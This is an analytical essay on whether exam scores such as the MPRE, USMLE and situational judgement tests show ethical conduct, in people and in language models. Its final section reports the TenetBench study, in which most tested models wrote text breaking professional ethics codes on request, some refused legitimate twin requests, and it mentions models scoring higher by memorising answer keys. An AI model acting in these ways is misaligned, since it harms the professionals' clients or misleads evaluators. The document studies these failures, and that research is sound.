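A panel's opinions would matter more if candidates who shared them became better doctors. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* (MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Webster and colleagues of 26 studies of SJTs in medical selection. The average correlation between SJT scores and later measures of performance was 0.32, with individual results from 0.04 to 0.72.

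A correlation of 0.32 means that SJT scores account for about 10 percent of the variation in performance (0.32² ≈ 0.10). If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates will also perform better about 60 percent of the time. The test therefore helps a medical school choose among thousands of applicants, but it predicts any one applicant's performance poorly. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because schools can follow up only the applicants they admit, and supervisors' ratings are unreliable.

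MacIntosh and colleagues meta-analysed SJTs in which candidates write or record an answer instead of choosing from a list. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, which usually has to generate the options itself. Across 27 studies, the average correlation between scores and outcomes was 0.22. It was 0.32 for outcomes that measured mostly the same qualities as the test, such as professionalism and communication, and 0.17 for the others. Only 17 of the 100 results they combined compared SJT scores with workplace evaluations, while 41 compared them with other selection assessments and 7 with measures of behaviour or professionalism. MacIntosh works in industry, but his co-authors include Amir Sam of Imperial College London, a prominent critic of the Foundation Programme's SJT.

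SJTs can predict some kinds of performance better than tests of knowledge. *The validity of a behavioural multiple-mini-interview within an assessment centre* cites evidence from the selection of British general practitioners, in which the SJT predicted performance in simulated consultations better than a test of clinical problem-solving did. But UCAT (2017), which runs an admissions test for British medical schools, found that the strength of the relationship between SJT scores and tutors' ratings of students varied substantially between versions of the same test used in 2013.

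Researchers have also disputed whether the Foundation Programme's SJT predicts serious misconduct. Sam and colleagues found no statistically significant link between doctors' scores and later disciplinary action. Sahota and colleagues reply that only 65 doctors in the data had faced such action. The study had estimated a 16 percent lower risk with higher scores, after adjusting for performance at medical school, but Sahota and colleagues calculate that it had only a 27 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. They are not neutral, since one of them works for a consultancy that designs selection tests, but their statistical point is sound. With so few cases, the study can't show whether the SJT predicts misconduct. The Foundation Programme has since stopped using the SJT to allocate places.

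Personality may partly explain why SJT scores predict conduct. According to *Assessing professionalism in mental health clinicians*, people who score well are often more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and these traits also affect how they treat patients and colleagues. A language model can learn from published guidance and practice papers which responses a panel prefers, without having any of these traits. Its score would predict its conduct as well as a person's score does only if whatever produced its answers also governed how it acted at work.

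## The pass mark and the scores above it

Medical schools use situational judgement tests to choose among applicants, so a higher score improves an applicant's chances. But a licensing exam has a pass mark, and a candidate who beats it by 40 points gets the same licence as one who just reaches it. What does a model have to do to reach the pass mark, and does a model that scores far above it have better ethics than one that scores just above it?

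### How examiners set a pass mark

Writing in NCBE's magazine, Kane and Kane (2018) say that examiners have to choose a pass mark because there is no true one to discover. In their view, a pass mark should be judged by whether it achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks. If the mark is too low, clients get incompetent lawyers. A mark that is too high keeps out people who could have represented clients well, and makes lawyers scarcer and more expensive.

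Kane and Kane compare setting a pass mark with choosing the dose of a drug. The choice would be easy if the drug did nothing below a certain dose and worked fully just above it. Exams are usually more like a drug whose effect grows slowly over a wide range of doses, so the data can suggest a range for the pass mark but not an exact value. In 1978 Gene Glass argued that educational standards tend to be arbitrary. Others replied that a standard can depend on judgment without being capricious if the people who set it have relevant expertise and can give reasons.

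One common way to collect these judgments is the Angoff method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff. A panel of practitioners first agrees on a description of the minimally competent candidate, the imagined borderline practitioner who only just deserves a licence. The panellists then go through the exam and estimate, for each question, the probability that this candidate would answer it correctly. The sum of the probabilities is the pass mark. Here is an invented example with five questions on legal ethics:

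| Subject of the question | Estimated probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Keeping a client's money separate from the lawyer's own | 0.9 |
| Revealing a confidence to prevent a death | 0.8 |
| Representing two clients whose interests conflict | 0.7 |
| Settlements that restrict a lawyer's future work | 0.6 |
| Disclosing a fraud that the lawyer was hired to investigate | 0.5 |
| **Pass mark** | **3.5 out of 5** |

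Panellists will disagree. If one panellist's estimates add up to 3.5 and a second's add up to 3.0, the average is 3.25. Small errors add up on a longer exam. A panel that is too optimistic by 0.05 on every question will set the pass mark for a 50-question exam 2.5 questions too high.

Nobody can score 3.5, so the examiners have to round. The minimally competent candidate has a 52 percent chance of passing if they require four correct answers and an 85 percent chance if they require three, assuming the panel's estimates are right and the answers are independent. Rounding matters much less with 50 questions, but a candidate whose ability is exactly at the standard still has only about an even chance of passing.

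The total also doesn't show which questions a candidate missed. Someone who gets only the question about clients' money wrong scores 4 out of 5 and passes. By the panel's estimates, a borderline human candidate would do this less than 2 percent of the time, so the examiners can mostly ignore it. They have less reason to ignore it in a language model, because some models have solved well-known riddles and then failed easier versions of them. A model could pass while missing questions that almost every human candidate gets right.

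The pass mark is also a compromise, because a higher one would exclude competent graduates and leave the public with fewer lawyers. That concern is much weaker for a model, since one good model can serve any number of clients and rejecting a model wouldn't waste anyone's three years at law school. A regulator deciding whether a model was fit to advise the public on legal ethics could reasonably require a score well above the human pass mark.

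### The MPRE's scale and its seven pass marks

The MPRE's scaled scores run from 50 to 150. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination (MPRE)*, NCBE set the average at 100 based on the scores of people who took the exam in March 1999. Because NCBE adjusts for difficulty, 29 correct answers on a hard version might earn the same score as 31 on an easier one.

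NCBE announced a national mean of 97.4 for March 2026, so that group did slightly worse than the 1999 group. But the average candidate still scored more than 11 points above the country's highest pass mark.

The table shows the most common pass marks among jurisdictions in 2025 and the highest one, with estimates of how many of that year's 60,954 examinees scored below each. NCBE publishes the score distribution in ten-point bands, so the estimates for 75, 85 and 86 assume that scores are spread evenly within each band.

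| Pass mark | Jurisdictions | Examples | Examinees below the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 8 | Pennsylvania, Georgia | About 14% |
| 80 | 20 | Florida, Illinois | About 20% |
| 85 | 21 | New York, Texas, Delaware | About 30% |
| 86 | 2 | California, Utah | About 31% |

South Carolina uses 77, New Hampshire 79 and Tennessee 82.

The exam has the same questions and tests the same Model Rules everywhere, but the pass mark varies by state. A score of 80 is a pass in Pennsylvania but not in Delaware. More than a sixth of all examinees score high enough for Pennsylvania but too low for California.

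Pass marks also change. Tennessee raised its mark from 75 to 82 for people applying to take the July 2018 bar exam, but let some people retaking the bar exam keep the old mark. Two applicants for the same bar exam could therefore both score 78 on the ethics exam, and only one would pass.

Of the 54 jurisdictions, 49 use a pass mark of 75, 80 or 85. A panel that added up probabilities would rarely arrive at a multiple of five, so most jurisdictions probably rounded a panel's result or chose a mark in some other way. The marks therefore can't be very exact measurements of minimum competence, though they may still be reasonable.

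LegalOn estimates that states' pass marks range from 28 to 32 correct answers out of 50. A candidate with a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly would pass about 77 percent of the time at the lower mark and 34 percent at the higher one. So "passes the legal ethics exam" is a poor description of a model scoring near these marks unless the claim names the state.

### What examiners claim for a higher score

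Differences between scores above the pass mark are still informative. Someone who scores 130 on the MPRE almost certainly knows the rules better than someone who scores 90. But examiners design and validate a licensing exam for one decision, whether a candidate has reached the minimum.

Margolis and colleagues write that scores from these exams are not designed to predict success in a job or to "distinguish among applicants who meet minimum eligibility requirements." They compare a licensing exam with a driving licence. A company hiring delivery drivers asks whether an applicant has a licence, then uses something else to choose among those who do. An employer that wants to rank applicants by test score needs a test designed for ranking and evidence that the ranking is meaningful.

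Kane and Mroch (2017), who both worked on NCBE's exams, say in *Testing Basics* that passing the bar exam does not ensure that someone will be a competent lawyer in all situations.

People nevertheless use licensing scores for other purposes. Margolis and colleagues describe a New York case, *Gulino v. Board of Education*, in which a court treated a licensing test for teachers as an employment test in practice. Working teachers had lost their jobs or missed promotions because of their results. American hospitals used scores on Step 1 of the USMLE to choose among applicants for residency, the training that follows medical school. The presidents of the organisations behind the USMLE defended this, arguing that hospitals needed some way to compare a growing number of applicants from very different schools. Critics replied that competition for high scores was damaging students' well-being. Since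 2022, Step 1 results have been only pass or fail.

A licensing score may be good evidence of something the examiners did not set out to measure, but showing this requires separate evidence. A claim that one model is more ethical than another because it scored 95 percent on the MPRE rather than 80 would need such evidence.

### Precision near the mark and far above it

An exam can measure some candidates more precisely than others. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, shows why. It puts candidates and questions on a single scale, so that the probability of a correct answer depends only on the candidate's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

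P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies her odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7.

Test information measures how precisely a test estimates a candidate's ability at a given level. Under the Rasch model, it is the sum of P(1 − P) over all the questions, where P is the candidate's chance of answering a question correctly. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of that sum. P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the candidate has an even chance of being right, and close to zero when she is almost certain to be right, so a question that everyone above a certain level gets right can't help to separate them.

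The table shows the results for 50 questions whose difficulty is exactly at the pass mark.

| Ability above the pass mark | Chance of answering each question correctly | Expected score out of 50 | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 unit | 73% | 36.6 | 9.8 | 0.32 |
| 2 units | 88% | 44.0 | 5.2 | 0.44 |
| 3 units | 95% | 47.6 | 2.3 | 0.67 |
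| 4 units | 98% | 49.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 units | 99% | 49.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The standard error five units above the mark is six times the standard error at the mark. The odds of a correct answer are more than seven times as high for a candidate five units above the mark as for one three units above it, but their expected scores differ by only about two questions. If a candidate answers all 50 questions correctly, the model yields no best estimate of her ability, because any higher value would fit the result better.

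Examiners can reduce this problem by including questions of different difficulty. Suppose the 50 questions are split equally among five levels of difficulty, from two units below the pass mark to two units above it, in steps of one unit. The standard error five units above the mark falls from 1.7 to 1.2, but at the mark itself it rises from 0.28 to 0.34. This makes the change unsuitable for a licensing exam, because examiners would make more mistakes about who should pass in order to better rank people who would all pass anyway.

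The MPRE's questions vary in difficulty, and candidates can guess, a possibility the Rasch model ignores. So the table shows the general pattern, not the exam's actual standard errors. NCBE doesn't seem to publish the MPRE's reliability, which Kane and Mroch define as how likely the same people would be to finish in the same order if they took the exam again. Longer exams are generally more reliable, and the MPRE has a quarter as many scored questions as the Multistate Bar Examination has in total.

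Reliability also depends on who takes the exam. MPRE scores in 2025 ranged from 55 to 146, with a standard deviation of 18.7, and fewer than one in 20 people scored 130 or more. The exam can rank such a varied group roughly correctly. It would rank ten language models much less reliably if they all answered nearly everything correctly, and a reliability figure calculated from human candidates wouldn't apply to them.

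### Telling two high scorers apart

A ceiling effect occurs when candidates all answer nearly every question correctly, so their scores hide differences in ability. Suppose one model would answer 96 percent of all possible MPRE questions correctly and another 99 percent. The weaker model makes four times as many errors, which would matter a great deal to a law firm that asked it thousands of questions. But on an exam with 50 scored questions, the expected difference is 1.5 questions, and the weaker model would tie or beat the stronger one about a quarter of the time.

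The number of questions needed to tell two models apart depends on how far apart their true accuracies, p₁ and p₂, are. For the usual standards in statistics (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none), each model must answer about this many questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For accuracies of 96 and 99 percent, n is about 420 questions per model, or more than eight full exams, if the models answer different questions. Giving both models the same questions can lower that number, because they will probably find some of the same ones hard. In the best case, where the stronger model never misses a question that the weaker one gets right, about 260 questions would be enough.

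Few tests of professional ethics have that many questions. On the 81 ethics questions at Level I of the CFA exams, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 96 percent and GPT-5 scored 95 percent. That is a difference of one question, which is too small a basis for choosing between them.

GPT-4 scored 74 percent on LegalOn's 500 questions in 2023, which left plenty of room for higher scores. The same questions could also just barely distinguish a model scoring 96 percent from one scoring 99 percent. But a longer exam can only measure more precisely how often a model agrees with the answer key, and that becomes less useful to know as scores approach 100 percent.

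### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong on one question in 50, a candidate who knows the law perfectly scores 98 percent. That error hardly affects a comparison between candidates at 60 and 75 percent, but one disputed question in 50 makes up most of the difference between models at 96 and 99 percent.

A bad key can even reverse the order. Let a be a model's accuracy on questions with a correct key, e the share of questions with a wrong key, and c how often the model gives the answer in the key on those questions. Its score is then:

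score = a(1 − e) + c × e

Above a certain point, a higher score can mean that a model has seen the test before. Suppose that 3 percent of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that answers 99 percent of the other questions correctly, and never gives the key's wrong answers, scores 96.0 percent. A model that answers only 97 percent of the other questions correctly, but has memorised the wrong answers, scores 97.1 percent.

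Serious errors are probably rare on the real bar exams, because NCBE checks questions carefully. Kane and Mroch describe how it analyses questions on the Multistate Bar Examination. Committees of experts review each question, and NCBE then tries it out on candidates without counting it towards their scores. Its staff look at how many people answer correctly, whether those people also do well on the rest of the exam, and who chooses each wrong option. If the strongest candidates keep choosing an option that the key marks as wrong, the key may be incorrect. People who write simulated questions for a study of language models can rarely try them out on thousands of law students first.

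This check works because strong candidates are usually right. If most of them share a misunderstanding with the question's writers, the statistics won't reveal the error. A model that knows the rules better than nearly all human candidates might then lose a mark for the correct answer, and the candidates' results would seem to confirm that the model was wrong.

Some questions are ambiguous even when the key has no mistake. When Leslie Levin took the MPRE, she thought the answer to one question differed between New York and New Jersey. A model that has learned a recent change to the Model Rules could also answer correctly under the new rule and be marked wrong, because the exam may still test the old one. Situational judgement tests are much more ambiguous. A model that scored 100 percent on one would have matched the panel even on the questions where good doctors disagree, which suggests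 memorisation more than wisdom.

### More knowledge of the rules

If the MPRE had thousands of questions and a perfect answer key, a higher score would reliably show that one candidate was better than another at answering MPRE questions. According to The Bar Examiner, NCBE adjusts scores so that a given scaled score always represents "the same level of knowledge." A candidate who improves from 90 to 140 has learned more rules and exceptions and applies them to the facts more accurately.

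Kane and Mroch's evidence for the validity of the bar exam also concerns knowledge. NCBE commissioned a survey of what new lawyers do and need to know, and it uses the results to decide what the exam covers. Scores on the Multistate Bar Examination rise with law school grades. Among people who have finished law school, they also rise with scores on the Law School Admission Test. There was no such correlation among students in their first month, which suggests that test-taking skill isn't enough to do well on the bar exam without legal training. This is decent evidence that the exam measures legal knowledge, but none of it is about how the lawyers later treated their clients.

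The exam has no questions about which of two permitted acts is better, so it can't show whether a lawyer who scored 146 would decide more wisely than one who scored 86 whether to report a client's chemical spill. If the higher scorer also has better judgment, it's because knowledge and judgment go together in lawyers for some other reason.

Knowledge helps people behave well, even above the pass mark. A lawyer who has never heard of the rule against settlements that restrict her future work may break it in good faith, while one who scored 140 probably knows it. So among people who mean to follow the rules, those with higher scores should commit fewer accidental violations. The same is probably true of language models that give legal advice. But a lawyer who steals from her clients usually knows the rules forbid it, so learning more rules won't stop her.

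### Doctors with higher scores

Evidence from medicine suggests that differences in licensing scores are meaningful even among people who have all passed. Researchers can link doctors' USMLE scores to hospital and state medical board records.

*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014) examined doctors practising in the United States who had trained elsewhere. These doctors must pass Step 2 CK to be certified. Patients of doctors with higher scores were less likely to die in hospital.

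A larger analysis, reported in USMLE's *New Study* (2023), covered nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania over three years, for five common diagnoses, and more than 1,750 family physicians and general internists. Doctors with higher scores had better patient outcomes. In *Exploring the Relationships Between USMLE Performance and Disciplinary Action in Practice*, Cuddy, Young and colleagues (2017) controlled for several other factors and found that doctors with higher Step 2 CK scores were less likely to be disciplined by state medical boards.

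These results show that differences in scores above the pass mark matter. If the exam only separated the competent from the incompetent, patients would do equally well with any doctor who had passed. As with situational judgement tests, the true relationship between scores and outcomes may be stronger than the studies suggest, because people who never passed did not become doctors and so could not be included. The researchers have an interest in the findings (Brian Clauser, one of Cuddy's co-authors, has worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the USMLE), but deaths and disciplinary orders are hard to slant.

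The relationship is modest, though, and it describes groups far better than individuals. Suppose, for illustration, that 3.0 percent of patients die under doctors with below-average scores and 2.8 percent under doctors with above-average scores. A study with 100,000 independent hospital stays in each group could detect that difference of 200 deaths, which is important for public health. But the average doctor in the Pennsylvania study had only about 114 of the hospital stays, so she would see on average 3.4 deaths if her score were below average and 3.2 if it were above. Nobody could tell from her patients' deaths which group she belonged to, and her exam score would be little help in predicting how any one of her patients would fare.

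The exams in these studies also mostly test medicine. Ethics makes up a small part of Step 2 CK, so the natural explanation for the lower mortality is that doctors who know more about pneumonia treat it better. The result supports using a model's medical score as evidence of its medical knowledge. The studies used scores for the whole exam, so they don't show that doctors with higher marks on the ethics questions behave more ethically.

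Cuddy and colleagues' result comes closer to ethics, since boards discipline doctors for misconduct. But boards also discipline them for poor care, and a doctor who knows less medicine is more likely to provide it. Even where the offence is dishonesty or neglect, the exam score may be a proxy for conscientiousness. A student who prepares thoroughly for Step 2 CK may become a doctor who checks test results and keeps proper records. Researchers can adjust for specialty or school more easily than for conscientiousness.

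A hospital that only wants to predict how doctors will perform doesn't need to know whether the score measures conscientiousness directly or is merely associated with it. The difference matters for a language model, because it can get a high score without the years of steady work a person usually needs. Its developers can also change its score and how it treats users independently of each other. To learn whether high-scoring models behave better, researchers would have to compare the scores of many models with their conduct, as these studies did for doctors.

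## From passing to conduct, in people and in models

A licensing board that admits someone because they passed an exam must infer from the options they chose how they will treat clients. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, divided this reasoning into four inferences, which Margolis and colleagues apply to licensing. The table shows each inference for a law graduate who passes the MPRE, and what could make it fail if a language model took the exam instead.

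| Inference | What the board concludes about the graduate | What could go wrong with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Her score reflects her own answers, given under standard conditions | The model has seen the questions before, or the key is wrong |
| Generalization | She would do about as well on other questions of the same kind | The model fails when one fact in a familiar case changes |
| Extrapolation | She will follow the rules when she has clients | The model gives the right answer in an exam and does something else at work |
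| Use | Admitting her is a sound decision | The board chose its pass mark for people with a law degree and a clean record |

A pass justifies a licence only if all four inferences hold. Examiners have well-understood ways of supporting scoring and generalization, such as standard testing conditions and exams long enough to cover the field. Margolis and colleagues consider extrapolation much harder to support. How well a doctor looks after patients depends on communication, teamwork and whether patients follow her advice, as well as on her knowledge. Someone who picks the right action on a multiple-choice test may also fail to take it in practice.

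The ideal evidence for a licensing exam would show that people who pass go on to perform competently and that people who fail do not. But people who fail never get a licence, so researchers cannot observe how they would perform in practice. Researchers therefore use indirect evidence, which for ethics has mostly been disciplinary records.

### Lawyers' exams and lawyers' discipline

The obvious study would match individual lawyers' MPRE scores with their later disciplinary records. No one seems to have published such a study, although the exam dates from 1980. It would require combining NCBE's scores with the states' disciplinary files.

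The Bar Examiner reports that MPRE scores strongly predicted Multistate Bar Examination scores in an NCBE comparison of data from 2013 to 2020. But according to Margolis and colleagues, Kane gives correlations of this kind little weight, because the second measure must itself be validated. Here, someone would still have to show that bar exam scores predict conduct.

Karp (2020), a recent law graduate writing a commentary for a legal news site, compared states instead of individuals. She reasoned that if the MPRE protects the public, states with higher pass marks should have fewer complaints and sanctions per lawyer. She found no relationship in data from 2014 to 2018, excluding 2017, with at least 40 states in each comparison.

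Her comparison could easily have missed a real effect. If a higher pass mark permanently kept out 5 percent of applicants, and those people would have broken the rules at twice the usual rate, the state's rate of misconduct would fall by only about 5 percent, and only after the new standard had applied to a whole generation of lawyers. Differences in how vigorously states pursue complaints would hide an effect of that size. Karp concedes that discipline is a poor measure of how well the public is protected. She quotes an American Bar Association report which found that some jurisdictions dismiss up to 90 percent of complaints, and that many of these describe legitimate grievances.

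Karp also looked at Illinois, where the state supreme court sanctioned 943 lawyers between 2011 and 2018. Only 14 had been in practice for less than five years, though such lawyers made up about an eighth of the profession. She concludes that experienced lawyers are the greater danger. Delay probably explains some of the gap, since a case can take years to reach the court. Either way, most of the sanctioned lawyers had taken their exams long before.

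*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021) is a stronger study. It compares lawyers who entered the profession with and without the bar exam, using the decision of four states in the 1980s to abolish the "diploma privilege", which had let some law graduates skip the exam. The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates in the first decade of their careers. The study concerns the bar exam rather than the MPRE, and public sanctions are rare, but the comparison is fairer than one between states with different disciplinary systems.

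Other evidence does connect exam results with discipline. Kinsler's *Is Bar Exam Failure a Harbinger of Professional Discipline?* (2017) used Tennessee records and found that lawyers who had needed more attempts to pass the bar exam were more likely to face discipline, particularly early in their careers. According to Above the Law's *Failed The Bar Exam?* (2018), Kinsler expected this because exam failure and discipline have similar causes. People fail the exam through poor study habits or weak academic skills, and lawyers mostly get into trouble through neglect and incompetence.

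These two findings are compatible. Every lawyer in Kinsler's data had eventually passed, so the exam had delayed the riskier ones without keeping them out. A failed attempt can therefore be a warning sign even if requiring the exam does little to reduce misconduct. Kinsler's explanation also depends on diligence, and the link between doctors' scores and discipline may too, but a model's wrong answers about the Model Rules don't come from laziness.

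How often people who know a rule follow it also seems to depend on the rule. Levin recalls that many lawyers at her large firm tried to follow the rules on advertising, fees and clients' money, but she cites evidence that lawyers do not report colleagues' misconduct even when the rules require it. A lawyer risks little by following the advertising rules. Reporting a partner may end a friendship or a career, a risk that candidates do not face when they correctly answer an exam question about it.

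### What predicts misconduct by doctors

Medical researchers have better data. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) studied 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003, and compared them with 469 graduates of the same schools and years who had no disciplinary record. Staff who did not know which doctors had later been disciplined searched the old student files for negative comments about behaviour, such as unreliable attendance at clinic or an inability to accept criticism.

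The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of later discipline for students with and without each characteristic. For exam scores, the ratio is for each one-standard-deviation increase in score.

| Record from medical school | Odds ratio for later discipline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Severe irresponsibility | 8.5 | 1.8–40.1 |
| Severely diminished capacity for self-improvement | 3.1 | 1.2–8.2 |
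| Any unprofessional behaviour above a set threshold | 3.0 | 1.9–4.8 |
| Score on the first licensing exam | 0.9 | 0.6–1.3 |

The exam in the last row is Step 1 of the USMLE or its predecessor. Papadakis and colleagues left these scores out of their main analysis because nearly 30 percent of the doctors' files lacked either the scores or another variable. At the lower end of the interval, a score one standard deviation higher would cut the odds of discipline by 40 percent, which would be a useful effect. The result is therefore compatible with Cuddy and colleagues' finding that doctors with higher scores on a later exam, Step 2 CK, faced less discipline. It is also compatible with no effect, unlike the evidence on student behaviour.

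*Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (2004) had already found the same pattern at one of the three schools, among graduates disciplined by California's board. Papadakis and colleagues excluded those graduates from the later study, so its result replicates the earlier finding with new cases.

The offences help to explain why behaviour was the better predictor, since most of these doctors probably knew, without needing an exam, that what they were doing was wrong. Unprofessional behaviour made up 74 percent of the 740 violations, and the most common type was misuse of drugs or alcohol. The violations also included criminal convictions, sexual misconduct and fraudulent billing.

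Even a good predictor identifies few offenders in advance. The study's estimates imply that about 39 percent of the disciplined doctors had a record of unprofessional behaviour as students, compared with about half that proportion of other doctors. HealthDay's *Bad Students Can Turn Out to Be Bad Doctors* reports that boards had disciplined 0.3 percent of American doctors, presumably in a single year. On those figures, the risk of being disciplined in that period is about 0.6 percent for a doctor with such a record and 0.2 percent for one without.

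Doctors can practise without a specialty certificate, so certified doctors can be compared with uncertified ones, a comparison that licences do not allow. Margolis and colleagues cite a study in which certified specialists in internal medicine were five times less likely to face discipline than uncertified ones, and another in which discipline became rarer as scores on the certification exam rose. Certified doctors have also completed extra training and chosen to be examined, so the exam can't explain the whole difference. Tests of judgement may predict conduct better than tests of knowledge. *PREview scores and applicant conduct indicators* describes a national analysis in which the situational judgement test PREview predicted which medical students their schools would dismiss for non-academic reasons, while grades and admission test scores predicted academic failure.

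### The argument from parity

Accepting a law graduate's pass but rejecting a model's seems to be a double standard. Bar examiners don't ask whether a candidate understands the rules deeply, agrees with them, or crammed them over a weekend. If a score of 90 is good evidence about her, the same score on the same questions should be equally good evidence about a model. A critic who objects that the model only reproduces patterns in text would have to explain how he knows that the graduate does more.

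Repeated testing also supports the argument, since a model can take hundreds of versions of the exam and its result need not depend on luck in one sitting. Margolis and colleagues mention a long-standing suspicion that professions use licensing to keep competitors out, which gives the public a reason to be wary when a profession changes its rules for a new kind of competitor. And since nobody seems to have shown that MPRE scores predict lawyers' discipline, a critic can't simply object that models lack a link between scores and conduct that has been proven in people.

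This argument is sound for knowledge. A model that answers 45 of 50 questions correctly has shown as much ability to apply the rules to short, tidy cases as a graduate with the same score, provided the questions were new to both.

It fails for conduct, because a test result can be good evidence about one candidate and poor evidence about another. A steady pulse is a sign of a healthy heart, but less so in a patient with a pacemaker. The general rule for updating on evidence shows what the difference depends on:

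odds of good conduct after a pass = odds before × (share of well-behaved candidates who pass ÷ share of badly behaved candidates who pass)

Suppose that 90 percent of law graduates would behave acceptably in practice, and that 80 percent of these pass the exam at the first attempt, compared with 60 percent of the rest. A first-attempt pass then raises the probability that a graduate will behave acceptably from 90 to about 92 percent (from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 12 to 1). Almost all of the confidence in a graduate who passes comes from what was already true of law graduates before the exam.

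For a model, both numbers on the right-hand side are in doubt. No one has established how often models behave acceptably in professional work. Well-behaved and badly behaved models may also pass at the same rate, because developers can change how a model treats users without changing what it knows about the Model Rules. In that case the fraction equals 1, and a pass doesn't change the estimate of how likely the model is to behave acceptably. Reaching different answers for the two candidates is not a double standard, because the same formula applies to both.

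A defender of parity can fairly reply that the fraction must be somewhat above 1, since a model that has never learned a rule can follow it only by accident. A failed exam is therefore more informative than a passed one, because a pass rules out only ignorance as a cause of misconduct.

### What examiners take for granted about people

A law graduate is likely to behave ethically even before she takes the MPRE, for reasons the exam does not check. She grew up among people who punished her for lying and expected her to keep promises. Examiners don't need to test whether she knows that a frightened client may not take in what she tells him. They can't assume such basic understanding in a language model, since some models have recommended overruling parents who had already consented to their child's treatment.

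The human candidate has also been through law school. Lawyers who took a bar exam and lawyers who didn't are sanctioned at similar rates, which suggests that schooling, or the kind of person who completes it, accounts for much of lawyers' good behaviour. A model has been trained on more legal text than any student has read, but nobody has watched it handle a client over several years.

Fear of sanction also helps deter misconduct in people. A lawyer tempted to borrow from a client's account knows that she could lose her income and her profession. The threat applies in her daily work as well as in the exam. A model has no career to lose. Its developer can lose customers or a lawsuit, which gives the developer a reason to prevent misconduct but does not deter the model during a task.

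Finally, the person who passes the exam is the one who goes on to practise. Testing organisations check candidates' identities because, as Margolis and colleagues explain, a credential would mean little if someone else had taken the test. A model's name gives less assurance that the system in use is the one that was tested. A law firm may run the model with different instructions from those the researchers used, or with less time to reason, and the developer may update it the following month. Each change can alter how the model behaves while the reported exam score stays the same.

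Eric Martínez's *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* is about the Uniform Bar Exam rather than the MPRE. He argues that the exam's tasks, especially multiple-choice questions, don't reflect what practising lawyers do, and that its content isn't the law of any particular state. For the same reason, he also doubts its value as a measure of human lawyers' competence. But a new lawyer has had other chances to learn the skills the exam doesn't test, and will have colleagues who notice if she hasn't.

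He also points out that people take the exam without books, whereas a model has absorbed so much text in training that it in effect takes the exam "open-book". The comparison isn't exact, because a model can misremember what it read. Lawyers can also look things up at work, so open-book conditions might even be closer to practice. Still, the comparison shows that a model's correct answer is not a sign of weeks of study, as a person's usually is.

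Martínez re-examined OpenAI's 2023 claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. That figure seems to have come from a February sitting, when most candidates are retaking the exam after failing. He estimates that GPT-4 scored at roughly the 48th percentile among people who had passed, and at roughly the 15th on the written part, which resembles a lawyer's work more than the multiple-choice questions do. The comparison group matters just as much for newer models.

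### Other supports for models

People who defend using models in professional work can answer that models have supports of their own. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, test them before release and monitor their use. In some ways this is better than what the professions do. A developer can put a model through 10,000 simulated clients, correct its mistakes and give every firm in the country an identical copy, which a law school can't do with a student.

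All of this could justify trusting a model, and the case against parity doesn't rule that out. The trust would then rest on the training and the tests of behaviour, though, and the exam pass would add little. That trust would also depend on whether safety training covers professional duties. Developers train models to refuse requests for weapons or malware, which are dangerous whoever asks. But a breach of professional ethics often looks like ordinary paperwork, and the same document may be fine for one client and forbidden for another.

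### Asking models to help break a code

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help professionals break their own codes of ethics. It drew on fifteen Russian-language codes, including those for advocates, notaries, physicians, auditors and journalists. An automated system selected suitable clauses, invented work situations in which each might be broken, and wrote 3,433 requests for texts that would violate the clauses. Each request has a legitimate twin set in the same situation, so a model can't get a good result by refusing everything.

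One kind of request, for example, is for a client statement that combines items the code requires the professional to list separately. Its twin might be a request for the itemised version. The models received only the request, without the clause or any hint that a code applied.

Another language model judged the answers. It recorded whether the tested model had done what the user asked, whether the text conflicted with the clause, and whether the tested model had refused or given a warning. A text that broke the clause counted as a conflict even if it came with a warning. Specialists with relevant qualifications checked a sample of the verdicts. The judge's agreement with their final labels on whether a text broke the clause was 0.915, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers swapped the clause for one from another profession's code, the judge withdrew 91 percent of its findings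 of a conflict, so those findings depended mostly on the clause rather than the tone of the answer.

Anichkov and colleagues tested fourteen configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, on 279 of the conflicting requests and their twins. Eleven produced text that broke the clause on more than 60 percent of the conflicting requests. The table shows seven of the fourteen.

| Model | Avoided breaking the clause | Did so by refusing | Broke it without a warning | Refused the legitimate twin |
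|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 66% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72% | 49% | 22% | 3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61% | 41% | 25% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35% | 26% | 63% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 10% | 62% | 0% |
| YandexGPT 5.1 | 24% | 8% | 69% | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 2% | 81% | 0% |

The best models were selective about what they refused. Claude Sonnet 5 refused about two-thirds of the improper requests and hardly any of the proper ones, so it was not refusing everything that sounded like professional ethics. It was the only frontier model tested, so the other models' results may not be typical of the strongest systems available.

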